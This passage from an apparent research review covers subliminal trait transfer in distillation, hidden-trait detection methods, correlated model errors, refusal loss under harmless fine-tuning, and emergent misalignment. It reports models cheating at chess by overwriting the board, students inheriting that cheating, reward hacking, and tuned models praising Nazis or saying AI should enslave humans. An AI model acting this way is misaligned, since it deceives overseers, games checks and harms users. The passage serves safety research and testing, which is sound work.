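Dubiński and colleagues tested whether skills and conditional behaviour can also be passed on this way. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in text, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on number lists, did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. A third teacher cheated at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original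 model.

These results are evidence against the idea that only simple preferences transfer. The steering-vector account also doesn't fully explain them, because no single vector reproduced the student's full counting ability. But the students always performed much worse than their teachers, and several experiments needed the teacher's probabilities or an especially favourable choice of which weights to train.

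### Finding a trait that nobody named

Reading the training data does little to reveal the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it did hardly better than chance. Researchers have therefore used the model itself to look for the trait.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt that best explains the data. If s* is the prompt the teacher had and s is a guess, the average error in predicting the teacher's text is

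error(s) = constant + KL divergence of the model with s* from the model with s

This is lowest when s = s*, so in principle one could recover the prompt from the numbers. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so their method, SALVE, first uses gradient steps to find a list of numbers that works in place of a prompt. It then has the model describe that list in words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". SALVE sometimes succeeded even with data that had not changed a student's behaviour. But the proof assumes that the trait came from a prompt, and a habit learned in reinforcement learning may have no prompt that describes it.

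STIFLE, a method from Egan and colleagues, needs no prompt. They have one teacher produce data for several tasks, train a separate copy of the student on each, and compare the changes in weights. A hidden trait should change every copy by about the same amount, while the changes from skills should vary with the task. STIFLE therefore looks for directions in which the average change is large relative to its variance. In a made-up example, a trait with an average change of 0.1 and a variance of 0.001 has a ratio of 100, while a skill with an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.5 has a ratio of 2. Researchers can then exaggerate the direction until the model starts talking about the trait, or remove it. On Qwen2.5-7B, exaggerating the direction revealed the planted animals, and removing it suppressed them with almost no loss of skill.

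STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, and it misses traits that the tasks themselves require, which might include a programming specialist's habit of cheating on tests. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, the "weight lens", which needs only one trained model and identified the trait of nearly every student tested. Tests of all three methods have mainly involved finding a single planted preference, which is far easier than searching a commercial model for an unknown fault.

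### What this means for production

Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student descend from the same base model, which is often the case when developers distil several specialists into one general model. The student already has any trait the base had, so the new risk comes from traits that a specialist picked up in its own later training, such as cheating on programming tests. Those traits might then spread to the student's other work.

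It is hard to say how large that risk is. Most experiments plant one strong trait, and the teacher shows it throughout a narrow set of data. The risk may be smaller in production, where each specialist supplies only part of the training, its quirks are probably weaker, and developers of large models usually train all the weights. But these developers also use far more data, which strengthened the effect for Feng and colleagues. They often use the teacher's probabilities too, and Tang and colleagues found that these passed on preferences with less training than text did.

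*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) describes the experiment closest to ordinary distillation. The researchers made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to meet a business goal. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They then trained smaller models with different bases on each teacher's answers. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B avoided the harmful option in 51.5% of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher, and in 28.1% after learning from the other. Refusals of plainly harmful requests showed no consistent change, so a standard refusal test would probably have missed the difference. The effect was weaker with teachers built on a Mistral model, and Granite showed little of it.

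There is less evidence from real pipelines. Askin and colleagues cite a study of production training in which removing the episodes where a model cheated for reward did not remove the misalignment that followed. Olmo 3's sycophancy is another likely case, since nobody introduced it deliberately and the preference data contained almost no examples of it. Unlike the number lists, neither case isolates a signal unrelated to the trait.

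Traits may also pass between models through reinforcement learning. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that a judge model's traits can reach a student through the judge's scores alone. Many developers, including the Olmo 3 team, use one model to grade another's answers.

Clean data doesn't guarantee a clean student, so developers need to test each teacher and judge before using it. In experiments by Askin and colleagues, misalignment spread to both new subjects and new kinds of task, though more easily to new subjects. Developers should therefore also test how a programming model gives advice or summarises documents. The tests should be broad, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also acquire preferences related to the teacher's own. Draganov and colleagues recommend keeping records of where training data came from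 and auditing the finished model. If a fault later turns up in one teacher, developers can use these records to identify which students to check.

A developer can also use the researchers' control, distilling one small student from the specialist and another from the model it was trained from, with the same prompts, then comparing the students' behaviour on a wide range of tests. A consistent difference would come from the specialist's later training. This requires an extra distillation run, and the tests should include the system prompts used in training, since Nief and colleagues found that a trait can disappear under a different prompt.

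Attempts to repair affected students have had mixed results. Askin and colleagues brought misaligned students close to their original behaviour by distilling from an aligned teacher. Tang and Yen used preference tuning to make their students more cautious, but students of the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than students of the unmodified one.

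## What fine-tuned models keep and lose of the original's behaviour

Fine-tuning, unlike distillation, starts from all of the original model's weights. It can still remove some of the original's traits and add others.

### Many systems from a few base models

In 2019, Drexler described a future economy of many separate AI services. About four years later, Matthew Barnett argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that this picture left out foundation models. In Barnett's invented example, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion. If building a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but each later one costs a thousandth as much.

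Barnett concluded that most of the important AI systems would be modified versions of a few base models, so a problem in one base could spread to products throughout the economy. But only a few firms could afford to build the best base models, which would make development easier to control. Barnett thought this benefit might roughly cancel out the danger.

Many open models share an ancestor. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models tagged as derivatives of four small ones. One of those four, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, is itself derived from a Qwen model. OpenAI can switch off every tuned version of GPT-4o, but nobody can recall open weights that other people have downloaded.

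In the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested having models from different lineages check each other's work. This helps only if the lineages make different mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set of questions, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

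Shared ancestry seems to make models agree more often on their errors. In the larger comparison, agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher for two models with the same architecture and 6.6 points higher for two from the same company, after allowing for differences such as accuracy. Architecture is only a rough guide to ancestry, because developers can train unrelated models with the same design. Close relatives can agree far more often, as with a Llama model that handles images and a text-only Llama model, which agreed on 97% of their shared errors. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, agreed on 99.9%.

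Pairs of models that differed in both company and architecture still gave the same wrong answer roughly 40% of the time when both were wrong, so most of the agreement above chance has no known link to ancestry. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that the size of the excess depends on how chance agreement is defined. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two unrelated models may choose the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this by estimating chance agreement from other models' wrong answers to the same question. They also argue that counting companies or model families is a poor way to judge diversity. They instead measure how much structure two models'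 responses share by testing how well a compression program can shrink them together. When they chose groups of five models with little shared structure, majority votes gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable groups.

Forecasting experiments compare different models with copies of the same one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between copies of a model and 0.40 between different models. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among N forecasters into the number of independent forecasters they are worth:

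effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies of the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than using ten independent forecasters would.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. However, it measured error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so an event that nobody could have foreseen gives every forecaster a similar error. The errors of three independent experts who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1, so these figures overstate how much the models have in common.

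Shared errors matter most when many organisations make the same kind of decision. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' choices had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20). Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the difference is due to shared mistakes.

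Exam answers don't show which traits survive fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this more directly with two older base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each base on its own instruction data and on the other's, then measured 32 cognitive biases. One was the framing effect, where a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data.

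Some of these biases hardly appeared before tuning. On a scale from −1 to 1, T5's score for one form of belief bias, in which prior beliefs distort judgements of an argument's validity, rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original instruction tuning, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. If Itzhak and colleagues are right that these differences come mainly from pretraining, a base model can pass on a tendency that would not show up in tests of the base model.

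### Refusals weakened by harmless training

During post-training, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so later training can undo this behaviour. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that even tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data could accidentally weaken refusals, as summarised in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025).

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how common this is in more recent open models. They trained LoRA adapters for eight chat models on five harmless datasets, with three runs of each combination. They also tuned all the weights of two of the models on three of the datasets. Of the 138 tuned models, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original model.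 The table gives the results for the LoRA runs.

| Model | Harmful compliance before | Range after tuning | Runs with a rise of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.3–59.0% | 9 of 15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 1.4–33.7% | 9 of 15 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 21.9–91.7% | 9 of 15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 1.7–23.6% | 4 of 15 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 0.3–47.6% | 10 of 15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 0.7–35.8% | 7 of 15 |
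| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 0.3–21.9% | 9 of 15 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 0.3–21.9% | 9 of 15 |

Tuning all the weights did more damage, raising compliance to 54–84% for Llama and 41–71% for Qwen3 8B.

How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the training data. Broad collections of instructions and answers usually weakened them, while school mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left them intact. The exception was OLMo 2, where the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Changing only the random seed typically shifted results by 5 points, and in one case by 26.

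*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples could raise a model's compliance with harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The same amount of tuning lowered accuracy on a science test by only about 10%. A customer who checked only whether the tuned model still did its job could easily miss that it refused fewer harmful requests.

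Medical tuning has had mixed effects on the safety of models already used in medicine. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that it had made one model, UltraMedical, safer but three others less safe. The paper recommends mandatory safety testing during the development of medical models.

### Why refusals weaken, and how to restore them

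A tuned model might comply with harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it still does but refuses less often. To find out which, Cao and colleagues used probes, simple formulas that classify a request as harmful or harmless from the model's internal activity. They fitted the probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its tuned versions.

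At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. But a few tokens later, just before the answer begins, models with weakened refusals typically kept only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. The more a model's compliance with harmful requests had risen, the less separation remained. The information that a request is harmful is therefore still present, but it has less effect on the answer. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that process sound.

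Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They measured how sharply small changes in weights affect refusals and factual answers. After harmless tuning, this sensitivity rose 11-fold for refusals in part of the last layer, but only 1.2-fold for factual answers. The choice of harmless examples made little difference, which is evidence against the theory that a few unusual examples cause most of the damage.

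The two teams disagree about where the change happens. Guo and colleagues identify the final layer as the main cause, while Cao and colleagues detected the change by the middle of the network in five of eight models. The teams used different models and measurements, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

Neither account fully explains why some data does more harm. Harmless examples pair requests with helpful answers, so each gradient step makes the model more likely to start answering. But this is also true of mathematics problems, which rarely weakened refusals.

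If the model still distinguishes harmful requests, restoring refusals should be easy, and Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples were enough. Starting the model's reply with the opening words of a refusal halved compliance with harmful requests without any training. LoRA also gave some protection, but less as the tuning data grew. A developer could mix safety examples into the customer's data from the start, much as OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's tuning. Guo and colleagues' results make this a sensible precaution, though they come from repairing a model after tuning, not from adding safety examples during it.

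### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also add harmful behaviour absent from both the original model and the tuning data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Each answer contained a security flaw that neither the user nor the assistant mentioned. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original. These answers included praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers, who first reported the effect in 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

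The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker ones. Training on secure code had no such effect. The tuned models still refused openly harmful requests, so emergent misalignment is a different problem from weakened refusals, and a test that only counts refusals could miss it.

In another control, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues therefore proposed that the apparent intent behind the assistant's answers matters more than the code itself.

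Later tests weakened this result, showing that a stated good purpose reduces the problem but does not always remove it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) put the same general questions inside a message about preparing material for a class, so that they resembled the training prompts. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, at 0.3%.

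Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, got results similar to those from insecure code by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect on the reasoning model o3-mini. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model that had never been through post-training, so it doesn't require earlier safety training.

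### Does the model adopt a persona?

The leading explanation is that narrow training strengthens a harmful persona that the model learned to imitate during pretraining. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. Someone who secretly gives customers insecure code might well give them bad advice too.

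Wang and colleagues tested the idea with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features. They looked for features that became more active after the harmful tuning, and found one that responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the tuned models made such answers less frequent. Some of the reasoning models wrote in their reasoning that they had a "bad boy persona".

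Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text associated with these features, they found many stories about villains and domination. Other features become weaker, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that reactivating some of them also makes tuned models behave well again.

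Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that personas explain too little. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal activity. After tuning, closer questions drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When they told an ordinary model to act as an evil character, distance made no difference. Changing only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

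They also found that different kinds of harmful training can change a model in different ways. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the changes in internal activity after training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction. For bad medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the direction of change produced by insecure-code training from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

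These results fit better with several harmful features, which become most active when a prompt resembles the training data, than with a single evil persona behind every case. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets strengthened different features and led to different kinds of harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the original model's internal activity helps predict which questions will get bad answers after tuning.

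In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the question is still open because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data. As a common test, they tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight harmful behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with almost the same overall misalignment score could differ widely in how they misbehaved.

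### How completely further training reverses it

A small amount of further training can reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and reduced its misalignment score to 0.1% by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. The remaining 0.1% came from one ambiguous answer. A similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a large improvement after only 40 examples in a model trained on risky financial advice, but suggests that both the harm and the recovery are brittle and depend on the data.

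Dubiński and colleagues found that good scores after such repairs can be misleading. They trained GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the prompt asked it to format its answer as Python code, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for standard questions. That is still a small fraction of the rate after training on insecure code alone, so the repair mostly worked.

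Mixing harmless conversations into the harmful data worked much less well. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions but 22.3% of those with the Python formatting. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. None of the tuned model's answers to someone bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were.

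A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as expected, so that the model is less likely to generalise from it. This also reduced misalignment on standard questions. But in some experiments misalignment returned under harmless instructions that resembled the training instruction or even stated its opposite.

These experiments used deliberately harmful data, which few customers would upload on purpose, but poor data could still get in by accident. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment when a quarter of the health advice in a dataset was subtly wrong. At 5%, the model still scored zero on their misalignment test, but the villain feature was already more active. A provider with access to the model's internal activity could monitor that feature as an early warning. Inspecting the training text alone is less reliable, because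 subliminal learning can pass on traits that no reader would notice in it.

### Which safety tests to repeat after tuning

A fault in the original model is a good reason to test its descendants for the same fault. Finding no faults in the original is much less informative about its descendants, because a small amount of tuning can weaken refusals or add new harmful behaviour.

After light tuning, the original model's results on tests of dangerous knowledge are more likely to still apply than its results on refusal tests, since factual accuracy changed much less than refusals did in Guo and colleagues' experiment. The most useful tests measure what the original can do when it does not refuse, because the tuned model may no longer refuse. After tuning as extensive as Cursor's, a developer would need to repeat the capability tests as well as the refusal tests.

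After every tune, developers should again test what the model refuses and how it answers ordinary questions outside the customer's field. Some of the prompts should resemble the tuning data and include the product's own system prompt, since Dubiński and colleagues found problems that appeared only with such prompts. A bank that tunes a model on its customer emails, for example, should also test it with unrelated questions written as customer emails.

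Safety tests can give misleading results for fine-tuned models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers to safety prompts, which automatic judges could not score reliably. Their conclusions also changed with the choice of benchmark. Running the original model through the same tests, as Domingues and colleagues do, at least shows which faults are new. Testers should also score coherence separately so they don't mistake nonsense for a refusal or harmful intent.

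The number of tuning runs to test depends on what the tester wants to know. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), written for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends several runs with varied settings to estimate how safe a tuning method is. A company about to release one tuned model needs to test that exact set of weights, because another run on the same data could behave quite differently.

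Finding rare faults also takes many test answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure when failures occur in a fraction p of answers, a tester needs about 3/p answers. For the 0.41% rate that remained after Dubiński and colleagues' repair, that is about 730 answers, all to the kind of prompt that can trigger the failure.

A provider that hosts tuned models can run the same tests on the original and on every model tuned from it, and refuse to serve any that fail. This is the kind of central control Barnett had in mind. With open weights, testing is left to whoever does the tuning, and the EU's compute threshold for modified models is far too high to cover fine-tuning on a few hundred examples.
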